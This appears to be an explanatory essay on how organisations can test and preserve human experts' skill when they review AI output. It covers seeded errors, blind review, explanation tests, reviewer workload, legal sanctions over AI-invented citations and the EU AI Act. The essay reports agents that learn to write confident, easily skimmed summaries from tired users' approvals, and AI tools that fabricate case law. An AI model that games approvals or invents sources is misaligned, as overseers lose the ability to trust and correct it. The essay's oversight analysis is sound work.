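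The protected period should end when the trainee reaches a standard of performance, and the number of cases this takes will vary. Pedersen and colleagues mention thresholds of 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women for reaching an adequate detection rate, so a trainee may reach the standard with male patients before female patients. A long protected period could also deprive patients of a real benefit, since the less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths in 39.5% of patients with AI and 31.9% before it. The supervisor, or an AI whose answer the trainee sees only after giving their own, should therefore review the cases before they affect treatment.

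Metacognitive feedback could be an inexpensive addition for everyone. Once a month, the software might show a dermatologist that she opened the AI's answer first in 240 of 300 cases, and prompt her to name the kinds of lesion she would now find hard to diagnose alone. The only trial of such feedback cited here involved fractions, so the earlier caution applies again.

The department can also produce some of the missing evidence. If it starts the monthly sessions with six dermatologists chosen at random and adds the other six a year later, it will have the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. Twelve people are too few for a firm answer, but several hospitals that used the same cases and timetable could combine their results.

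## Testing whether the expert still understands and contributes

Even if practice keeps dermatologists able to diagnose lesions on their own, they may stop trying once they see the AI's label. A manager who suspects this will probably first check the *override* rate, the share of the AI's answers that an expert changes. The software can record it automatically, but it is a poor measure of what the expert understands or contributes.

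### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and three dermatologists each review all 1,000 answers.

| | AI errors corrected | Correct answers wrongly overridden | Override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A** | 20 | 0 | 2% | 100% |
| **Reviewer B** | 10 | 10 | 2% | 98% |
| **Reviewer C** | 0 | 20 | 2% | 96% |

Reviewers A, B and C have the same override rate, but A makes no mistakes, B is exactly as accurate as the AI alone would have been, and C makes the results worse.

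Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 2% to 1%, the AI may have improved, the cases may have become easier, or the dermatologist may have stopped looking. The same problem arises when people supervise agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention to what they approve. They may approve nearly everything, but so would a careful person supervising an excellent agent. Setting a target would make the rate even harder to interpret, since a reviewer can reach 2% by overriding every fiftieth answer, whether or not it was wrong.

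The override rate is more useful once someone finds out which overrides were right, but it still leaves out the AI's errors that the dermatologist accepted. Relative self-reliance covers these errors, but only where the hospital has her first answer and knows the correct one. In ordinary work the hospital often has neither, so it needs some cases in which it already knows that the AI's answer is wrong.

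### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake placed among real cases to test whether reviewers catch it. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A hospital could add photographs of past patients with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses to a dermatologist's queue, each with a wrong AI label. The best seeds are mistakes the AI made during validation, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

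Suppose a dermatologist receives 30 seeded errors and catches 21, or 70%. With so few cases, her true catch rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.7, n is 30, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives (0.764 ± 0.176) / 1.128, or roughly 52% to 83%.

The hospital can therefore say that she probably catches more than half of such errors but misses at least one in six. It can't tell whether she meets a standard of 80% or is worse than a colleague who caught 25 of 30, because chance could easily produce that difference.

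The catch rate also helps to interpret her overrides. If she made 20 overrides in 1,000 cases and the AI made about 20 errors, a catch rate of 70% suggests that about 14 of her overrides were right (plausibly 10 to 17) and the other six or so replaced correct answers. She would then have raised accuracy from 98% to 98.8%, which makes her better than Reviewer B and worse than Reviewer A.

A team's result is more precise. If 12 dermatologists each receive 30 different seeds and together catch 252 of the 360, the rate is again 70%, but the interval narrows to about 65% to 75%. A manager can then say that the department misses between a quarter and about a third of such errors, which is enough to justify changing how the department works. But the total does not show who needs help. Even if all 12 were equally good, the highest scorer would typically catch about 25 and the lowest about 17 by chance.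 Each reviewer also needs different seeds, because if everyone received the same 30, the result would depend heavily on how hard those 30 were.

Reviewing 30 seeds at two minutes each takes only an hour, but measuring one person precisely takes many more seeds. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side takes about 320. A dermatologist who sees 300 cases a month, with one seed for every 100, would need almost nine years to review that many.

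Seeding errors may make the dermatologist more alert than she normally is, so the audit may overstate her usual catch rate. People miss rare faults more often than common ones, probably because a reviewer who has just seen 200 correct answers expects the next to be correct too, and seeding makes faults less rare. Adding ten seeds to 1,000 cases raises the number of faults by half if the AI made 20 errors, but multiplies it by six if the AI made only two.

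A hospital could avoid this by seeding errors all the time, so that audits take place under normal working conditions. This might also keep reviewers alert. However, reviewers who expect seeded errors may start overriding correct answers, and a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. The hospital should therefore track wrong overrides as well as the catch rate.

**Removing the seeds** before they do harm is essential. The safest seed is a past patient's photograph under an invented name, because nobody is waiting for the result, but the software must still keep it out of letters, bills and statistics. Altering the AI's label for a current patient is more realistic, since the dermatologist can examine the person. It is also much more dangerous, because she may miss the error and send someone with melanoma home.

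If a hospital plants false labels in live cases at all, the software should hold the result when the expert signs it and tell her which label was false. A colleague who never saw the false label should then confirm the diagnosis, because she may still be influenced by it. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of all planted labels and check every day that none remains. A hospital that can't guarantee this should use only stored cases. For the same reason, a software company should plant faults only in a copy of its code that never reaches customers.

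**Fairness to staff** requires telling them in advance that the department uses seeded errors and what it will do with the results, but not which cases are seeded. Reviewers should receive seeds of similar difficulty and be able to dispute them, since the "known" answer may be wrong. Telling them about a miss immediately lets them learn from it. Scores on 30 seeds vary too much by chance for a department to rank or discipline people by them.

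### Unaided baselines

An *unaided baseline* is how well a person performs a task without the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a good way to measure one. Eight pathologists each diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without an AI, with four weeks between rounds to reduce the influence of memory. They were right in 83.2% of cases without the AI and 91.7% with it. Because each pathologist did both, differences in skill between people could not explain the gap.

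The pathologists' agreement with one another also rose when they had the AI, from 0.55 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this increase may come from following the same AI, so growing agreement among staff does not show that their own judgment has improved.

Comparing people's scores with and without AI shows how much the AI helps them. To learn how much they improve on the AI, a department also needs the AI's own score on the same cases. To detect deskilling, it has to repeat the test without AI over time. If a dermatologist diagnoses 20 stored cases a month and gets about 85% right, her score would have to fall by more than 6 points between one year and the next to be distinguishable from chance. For a department of 12, a fall of about 2 points in the average score would be enough, provided the cases are equally hard in both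 years.

A baseline only measures what a dermatologist can do in a test, and she may not do the same on a busy afternoon with the AI's label in view. It is therefore most useful when combined with seeded errors. If she scores well unaided but misses many seeded errors, she probably has the skill and is deferring too readily. If she does badly on both, she probably needs teaching or practice.

### Blind second review

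In a *blind second review*, another expert judges a sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first expert's. It requires no deception and tests people on the AI's real errors. It also covers cases where the first expert agreed with the AI.

But it is a slow way to find rare errors. The dermatologist who raised accuracy to 98.8% left 12 wrong answers in 1,000. A colleague who reviewed 100 of those cases at random would see about one of them. If the colleague is right 85% of the time, she would disagree with about 16 of the 100 answers, and about 15 of those disagreements would be her own mistakes. Someone would have to settle each disagreement with a biopsy or a panel. She may also overlook the same errors as the first dermatologist.

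Blind review is better suited to work without a single right answer, such as a legal opinion. A second lawyer can read the AI's draft and the expert's final version, unlabelled and in random order, and say which would serve the client better. If she prefers the draft as often as the final version, the expert's edits may be adding little. She needs the client's file, because the most valuable edit may be a fact about the client that the AI did not have. Even with the file, she may prefer whichever text is more fluent.

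### Theoretical computer science in 2026

None of these tests requires an expert to explain anything. Theoretical computer scientists, who study what computers can do and how many steps it takes, have had to think hard about explanation because AI can now prove theorems they had pursued for decades.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 results on 6 October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof-checking program Lean had certified this proof, but as far as Aaronson could tell, humans had understood almost none of the 372 proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

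Moshkovitz then studied the proof with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within about a month she had given two whiteboard talks on it. In Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic*, her husband says she probably understands it as well as anyone does. An expert can therefore come to understand a result after an AI has found it, and can use an AI to do so.

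She did not need to check the proof's individual steps, because Lean had done that. But Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that if someone translates a theorem into Lean's language incorrectly, Lean verifies a different theorem from the one intended. Noticing this takes a person who understands the theorem.

*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on 23 November, explicitly describes how they and AI divided the work. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one without random choices in time proportional to the size of the network, which had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI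 had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They said they had carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

Verifying and simplifying a proof can take a lot of understanding, since anyone who removes a step needs to know that the proof works without it. The authors say they were engaged in the work even though they did not have the main ideas, but readers have to take such accounts on trust. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects researchers to word AI disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees use the disclosures to judge them. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, doubts that reviewers can do much with disclosures anyway, because authors are already accountable and referees should already be checking for errors.

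The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, now asks authors for disclosure and a demonstration of understanding. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The committee feared that some speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. For the 2027 conference, it limited each author to five submissions and made the papers public with their authors' names, saying authors should be "willing to stand behind their work".

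Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the result. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but an author has to give the talk and be visible in the recording. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The committee describes its new rules as experiments.

The public list of STOC submissions contains 1,665 papers. Watching a 25-minute video for each would take about 690 hours, or 7 hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is manageable, but committee members can't ask the author questions when they watch a recording.

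Hiring committees can question candidates to test whether they understand their work. Fortnow quotes a statement in which a group of theory faculty urge committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, plus any number of earlier ones. Committees should then test the candidate's understanding more thoroughly than before, for example with a blackboard talk or a more mathematical interview. The limit makes this practical, since a panel can spend 20 minutes on each of three papers but not on each of 30. Huiberts says in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that judging people by a few chosen papers is already common in Europe.

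### What an explanation proves

A good prepared talk is weak evidence that an author understands her paper, because she can ask an AI for an explanation of it, the likely questions and good answers, and rehearse them all. STOC set the deadline for videos two weeks after the deadline for papers, which leaves plenty of time for this. Rehearsal can also produce understanding, and help from an AI did not make Moshkovitz's talks worse. A test of understanding should therefore check whether the speaker can go beyond what she prepared.

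A few minutes of questions can give better evidence that an author understands a paper than a long presentation. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 95% of authors who understand their paper can give a good prepared talk, and so can 60% of those who don't. A good talk then multiplies the odds that the author understands the paper by 95/60, or about 1.6. If 80% of authors who understand their paper could answer an unfamiliar question about it, but only 10% of those who don't could, a right answer would multiply the odds by 8.

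Even a convincing answer doesn't show who had the ideas, because a mathematician can understand a proof perfectly without having contributed to it. This may not matter to conference organizers who want clear talks, but it matters to a department trying to predict what a candidate will discover next. A dermatologist's explanation of one case also doesn't show that she pays attention to the other 299 she sees that month.

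Skilled experts can also do badly on explanation tests. Some are nervous or working in a second language. Others reliably recognise a problem but can't say how, like the nurse who sensed a cardiac arrest. If such experts do well on seeded errors and unaided cases, a department should not conclude from a poor explanation that they lack skill.

The examiner has to understand the material too, which can be the hardest requirement to meet. In early October 2026, hardly anyone could have examined an author on the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Fortnow suggests that an AI could interview candidates about their research and their part in it, although he suspects departments would be uneasy about this.

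### Questions that are hard to rehearse

The most informative questions are about what would follow if part of the problem changed. Suppose that in a network of four towns, a link costs 1 between A and B, 2 between B and C, 3 between C and D, 4 between A and D, and 5 between A and C. The cheapest way to connect all four towns is to use the first three links, which cost 6 in total. Someone could memorise that answer, but to work out how far the price of the link between C and D could rise before a different set of links became cheaper, they would have to know why that link was chosen. The answer is 4, because above that price it is cheaper to reach D from A.

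Examiners can ask questions of this kind in any profession:

| What the examiner asks for | About an algorithm for spanning trees | About a harmless skin lesion |
|---|---|---|
| **A changed case** | What does the algorithm do if all links cost the same? | Would you still send the patient home if the patch had doubled in size since spring? |
| **A missing condition** | If we drop this assumption, which step fails? Give an example. | Without which of these features would you have ordered a biopsy? |
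| **A false step** | I have altered one line of this proof. Which one? | Which statement in this justification does not fit the photograph? |
| **A limit** | For which similar problem would this method not work, and why? | On what kind of skin would this sign mislead you? |

The examiner can plant an error and ask the expert to find the false step. This request comes closest to testing whether the expert could notice if the AI were wrong, and it is harder to rehearse because the examiner can change a different line each time.

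Follow-up questions also reveal when a professional is relying on outside evidence rather than her own understanding. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. A developer who defends a program by saying it passed its tests has given a reason to rely on it, but has not shown that she knows how it works. An examiner could ask which inputs the tests leave out, and what the program would do with one of them.

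A dermatology department could run a modest version of this. Each month, a colleague might pick two of each dermatologist's recent cases at random and discuss each one with them for ten minutes, with the AI's analysis hidden. For 12 dermatologists, this would take eight hours of staff time a month, counting both people. The colleague should sometimes include a case in which the AI was wrong, to see whether the dermatologist notices.

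The conversations should be in person, because in a video call an AI could listen to the questions and supply the answers. Examiners should also keep writing new questions, because people can rehearse the old ones once candidates or colleagues have passed them around.

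## Giving the expert enough time, authority and responsibility

A dermatologist who does well on all these tests may still approve wrong labels on an ordinary working day, because she has too many to check. Suppose her hospital's AI produces 400 outputs a day that need her approval, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 20 hours, and she can check only 160 in an eight-hour day. If she signs all 400 anyway, she has 72 seconds for each, assuming she takes no breaks and talks to no patients.

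### What to do about the other 240

The hospital can produce fewer outputs, hire more reviewers or choose which outputs to check. To compare these remedies, suppose that eight of the 400 outputs are wrong and that a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in outputs she checks properly. Suppose also that six of the eight errors are in 100 outputs the hospital can identify as high-risk, such as those about moles that have changed.

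| Arrangement | Hours of checking a day | Errors that get through | Outputs nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks 160 at random | 8 | 5.8 | 240 |
| One reviewer checks the 100 high-risk outputs and 60 of the others at random | 8 | 3.5 | 240 |
| Several reviewers check all 400 | 20 | 2.4 | 0 |
| The AI handles only 160 cases, chosen at random | 8 | 1.0 | 0 |

Checking the labels on all 400 cases would take two and a half people working eight hours each without a break. At a more realistic six hours each, the hospital needs more than three. Limiting the AI to 160 cases lets the fewest AI errors through, but someone has to deal with the other 240 patients in another way. Such a limit works better where much of the output is optional, such as extra drafts that a firm generates only because they take little effort to produce.

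Choosing outputs by risk catches twice as many errors as choosing at random, for the same hours. That gain depends on how well the hospital sorts outputs by risk, which the 60 random checks a day are there to test. Over 20 working days, the reviewer would check 1,200 outputs that the hospital had rated low-risk. She would expect to find five or six errors if the sorting works, whereas 20 would mean the hospital is sorting badly.

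Skimming all 400 may work as well as checking some of them properly. At 72 seconds each, she would let fewer errors through than with the random 160 if she caught more than 28% of them, and fewer than with the risk-based choice if she caught more than 56%. A hospital could use seeded errors to measure what share she catches. However, hurrying may also lead her to make more wrong overrides, and her signature would suggest a proper examination that she did not make.

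If the hospital can't afford any remedy that covers every output, it should record that nobody reviewed the other 240, and it should not describe them as "clinician-reviewed". It has then handed those cases to the AI, which may be reasonable if the AI is good enough.

### Agents and the people who oversee them

The time budget is harder to work out for an AI agent, because a single task may involve dozens of steps. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents wear down the people who oversee them. While trying to get a job done, the user must also grant the agent permissions, judge whether its choices are accurate and safe, and foresee what its actions might lead to. The material she needs for this, including the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and its exchanges with other agents, appears faster than she can read it. Repeated requests for permission then cause the approval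 fatigue described earlier.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they suspect that the agent can then get worse too. If developers train the agent on users' approvals as a sign of success, quick approvals from tired users will teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next user's check even more superficial.

The argument is persuasive about fatigue during a working day but less so about lasting harm. The evidence for lasting harm comes partly from developers' accounts of their own work and from a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The colonoscopy studies, which measured performance directly, did not settle whether the harm lasts.

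Some of their proposals to developers would save time as well as attention. An agent could have fixed limits on what it may do alone, so it interrupts people only for decisions that need human judgment. It could finish a unit of work and present the changes together instead of asking about each one. Software could check whatever doesn't require judgment. The agent could also stop for explicit verification before a step with serious consequences, such as deleting files.

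Mitchell and colleagues say employers should schedule breaks and divide long periods of oversight into shifts. Employers should also stop setting volume targets, and should not give oversight to anyone who benefits when the output is approved. They could also watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that fail to rise when the work becomes more complex. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance.

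Against the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they argue that an agent acts, while a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but don't think these will solve the problem, because a tired person may not read a better log and no interface can correct an unrealistic workload set by a manager.

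The last objection is that human oversight will become obsolete as developers get better at alignment, i.e. making AI do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that alignment training often relies on ratings from the same overstretched users. Their reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a human check can stop helping long before an AI is perfectly aligned. But in that case the employer should openly hand the task over to the AI rather than keep a tired person approving its work.

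### Does responsibility make people more careful?

An employer might hope that telling professionals they are responsible will make them check more carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 licensed physicians in four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, rated their confidence, and then saw a diagnosis and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own.

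The groups differed only in what they read about responsibility. One group read nothing about it, another read that the physician was fully responsible, and a third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. In the "dynamic" group, the software raised the physician's responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses that were right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
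|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, although an effect of up to 9 points in either direction can't be ruled out. The dynamic group did 12.5 points better than the group that read nothing (plausible range 4 to 21). Equal responsibility clearly made physicians' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. It may also have lowered their accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance.

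The confidence figures need some caution because they don't seem to match Liu and Wu's definition of the gap. They define it for each case as the distance between a physician's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. A gap of 0.04 would then mean that physicians were nearly certain of their right answers and had almost no confidence in their wrong ones, which is hard to believe when they got 28% of the cases wrong. The figures make more sense as average confidence minus average accuracy.

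Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility equally led physicians to leave some of the effort to the AI, but they did not measure this. The equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses at similar rates, so the dynamic group seems to have been better at choosing which ones to change. A well-timed prompt to look again might have had the same effect without mentioning responsibility. The groups were small, and nobody faced a real patient or lawsuit. Liu and Wu warn that people may start ignoring such prompts over time, and a dermatologist with 400 outputs a day would see many more of them than these physicians did.

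The trial still gives employers little reason to think that a statement of responsibility can make up for a lack of time. A prompt that appears when the expert and the AI disagree is easy to add and worth testing, but it won't help when they agree on a wrong answer.

### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Real penalties might have a stronger effect than a statement on a screen, and courts have imposed many on lawyers whose filings cited cases that an AI had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-fabricated material in filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

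Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases in the database involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October. Of these, 587 involved lawyers, and only 116 of those recorded a professional sanction. The database can't show how common invented citations are, because it leaves out those that no court noticed.

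*LNU v. Blanche* (2026) shows how a court assigns responsibility when several people and an AI have prepared a document. The Ninth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, disciplined two lawyers at an immigration firm. Unlicensed law graduates had written the firm's legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases they cited. The opening brief cited two cases that do not exist and attributed quotations to two real cases that do not contain them.

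When the lawyers discovered the invented cases, they told the court that the cases were typographical errors. At the hearing, one of them said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. They later said they had not suspected AI because the firm banned it and required its writers to check their citations.

The court accepted none of this as an excuse. It did not object to the use of AI, but held that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", however they or their staff produced the text. By signing, lawyers attest that they have reviewed the document, which includes reading the authorities it cites. The ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. They might have received lighter penalties if they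 had admitted using AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief.

Honesty also seems to have helped a lawyer in Delaware. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

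The rule in *LNU* does not allow lawyers to check only a sample of the cases they cite. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes 15 minutes to read, a lawyer needs seven and a half hours before they can honestly sign it. A firm that allows two hours is asking its lawyers to sign for cases they have not read, regardless of its AI policy. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The chair of its AI subcommittee still filed quotations that did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court did not penalize the firm but ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

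Better AI may also make it harder to enforce lawyers' duty to read the cases they cite. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but the Ninth Circuit warns that lawyers and judges are more likely to miss a real case cited for something that isn't in it. So even if fewer invented cases turn up, lawyers could be citing as many unread cases as before.

### Blame without control

It was fair to hold these lawyers responsible, because they could have read the cases or declined to sign. The managing lawyer had presumably also approved the way his firm worked. It would be less fair to hold an employed dermatologist with 400 outputs a day responsible if she cannot reduce the number, refuse to sign or switch off the AI. Her name is still on the 240 unchecked labels, including any where a melanoma is missed.

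The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The hospital in the example gets nearly all the speed of full automation and still has a person to blame for failures. The worry is realistic in medicine, where Liu and Wu note that the main burden of liability often falls on the individual clinician.

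Patients benefit when a person must answer for a diagnosis, so removing the expert's name from the results would not solve the problem. She needs enough control to be fairly held responsible.

She should be able to refuse to sign an output she has not had time to check, without asking permission or losing pay. She should also be able to delay. If she has checked 160 outputs by the end of the day, the rest should wait or go out marked as unreviewed, under a rule the hospital has set in advance. Waiting can also harm patients, so urgent cases must come first. She should be able to escalate to a named manager who can add reviewers or pause the AI. The manager should have to reply in writing, so that there is a record of who made the decision if she is told to continue at 72 seconds a case.

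The authority to delay cases may exist only on paper. If the queue exceeded 160 on most days last year and nobody delayed a case, staff probably did not feel free to do so. Small obstacles also matter. If approving a label takes one click but overriding it requires a ten-minute form, a reviewer who overrides 5% of outputs can check only 137 a day instead of 160, and she has a reason to let doubtful labels pass.

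### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this authority compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring and in regulated products such as medical devices. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
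- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Organisations that use such a system have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classifies by their use, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, which would normally include an AI that reads skin lesions. A design already on the market by then may not have to meet the new requirements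 if it stays unchanged. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for products where other European law protects people at least as well.

The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Neither article specifies how much time an overseer must have. A regulator could read "support" as including time, but a hospital could claim to comply by giving one trained dermatologist an override button and 400 outputs to review a day. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there may be exceptions for police and border control.

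*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on developers and so neglecting design and context as causes of automation bias. The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness alone is probably a weak protection. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked for proof of human oversight often point to an organisation chart. Much better proof would be a time budget and a record of how often staff refused, delayed or escalated, and what happened next.

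### Loosening oversight in stages

A reviewer's workload can also fall because the AI has shown that it needs less checking. Suppose a health authority lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, and loosens the oversight in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

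This is a sensible way to use a physician's time. The physicians check most closely when people know least about the AI, and the short list limits the harm the AI can do. At three minutes each, the first 100 approvals take only five hours. But reaching the 100th patient shows only that 100 people have used the service, so each step should also depend on what the physicians found.

Before physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, they should know how often they had to correct one. If they found no serious error in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they corrected five, the rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, and it would be too early to stop unless the corrections were trivial. The approvals are weak evidence if the physicians were just clicking through them. A blind second review of the same 100 patients would be better evidence and would take another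 five hours. Disagreements should count most when they involve something a later review could not undo, such as prescribing a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy.

Moving to weekly samples requires evidence about how patients fared as well as about their prescriptions. After 500 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about six in every 1,000 patients. A prescription that looks correct on the day can also turn out badly, because the rash was not acne or the treatment irritated the skin. This takes weeks to learn, so the second stage should last until most of its patients have reported back, even if the 500th signs up within two weeks.

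In the last stage, the physician's chance of noticing errors depends on the sample size. If the error rate rises to 5%, a random sample of 20 prescriptions has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, while a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Twenty a week may be enough for a cream that causes mild irritation, since the physician would very probably see an error within a month, but it would be too few for a drug that can cause serious harm in days.

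Someone who does not profit from less checking should approve each step, and the rules should also set out when to go back to more checking. Good reasons would be a serious error, an error rate above the agreed limit or a new drug on the list. A new version of the AI would be another, because the first 500 patients' results are for the old version.

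## Telling clients what the AI did and where its limits lie

Under such a scheme, a physician would probably never see the 5,000th patient's prescription, but it would look the same as the 50th patient's. Unless someone tells them, the 5,000th patient may believe that a physician assessed their rash, and would then be trusting an assessment that no physician made. A patient who knew this might ask for an appointment or watch the rash more closely.

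### What a client needs to know

"I used AI" could mean that an AI searched for information, drafted a document, recommended an answer or made the decision. A solicitor who uses AI to find 30 judgments and then reads them herself is giving her own opinion. If the AI also drafts the advice and she corrects only the style, the client gets the AI's opinion under her name.

The client also needs to know what the expert checked. A lawyer who says "I reviewed the AI's work" might have read every judgment it cited, or only confirmed that they exist. A dermatologist should say whether she examined the skin, the photograph or just the AI's label.

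The AI's reliability on the client's kind of case also matters, because an overall figure is little use to a patient whose type of lesion was rare among the test cases.

Finally, the client needs to know who is accountable for the result. When a hospital openly hands a task over to an AI, the hospital may be accountable rather than any one doctor.

Leaving out any of this can mislead a client even if everything else the client hears is true. A clinic could accurately tell a patient that an AI read the photograph, that the AI is right 95% of the time and that a named dermatologist is responsible. The patient would probably still assume the dermatologist had looked at the photograph.

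### Whom clients judge when an AI corrects an expert

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* reports an experiment on how people judge an expert whose work an AI visibly checks. The 157 participants played students planning their courses with an adviser, and they could not check the advice themselves. The adviser either worked alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or had an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. In three of the six conditions, the adviser at first failed to notice that the student had chosen an invalid course. The adviser then found the mistake in a rule book or the AI pointed it out, so every student ended up with a valid schedule.

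Participants trusted advisers who had made the mistake less. They also rated them lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence, and were less willing to use them again:

| Willingness to use the adviser again (1 to 7) | No mistake | Mistake, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser alone** | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| **Adviser asked the AI to check** | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| **AI checked automatically** | 5.9 | 5.3 |

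The fall looks smaller when an AI was involved, but the difference could be due to chance. People who had watched the AI catch a mistake trusted it no more than people who had seen it find nothing wrong.

Both reactions seem fairly reasonable. The mistake was real evidence about the adviser, but participants could learn little about an AI from a single correction. The AI was always right and never indicated how sure it was, so they had little to judge it by. The researchers infer that people hold the adviser responsible, but they measured trust and did not ask about responsibility. Still, a professional should not expect clients to blame her less if she mentions an AI.

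In a follow-up, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in a setting where mistakes could matter more. They showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician made either two mistakes or none, and checked the scan by consulting a reference book, asking an AI, or using an AI that monitored the scan automatically. The final scan was always satisfactory.

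In a combined analysis of these results and the advising data, mistakes again lowered every rating of the human expert, with no sign that the penalty differed between the two settings. Trust in the AI again did not clearly depend on whether the expert had made mistakes.

How the AI was used affected perceived expertise only in the medical setting. Participants rated technicians' expertise at 5.7 out of 7 with automatic checking, 5.0 when the technicians asked the AI and 4.6 when they used the book. Some participants saw asking the AI as a sign of inexperience, while others thought it conscientious. The stakes were higher in the medical setting than in advising, but this may not explain the different results, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

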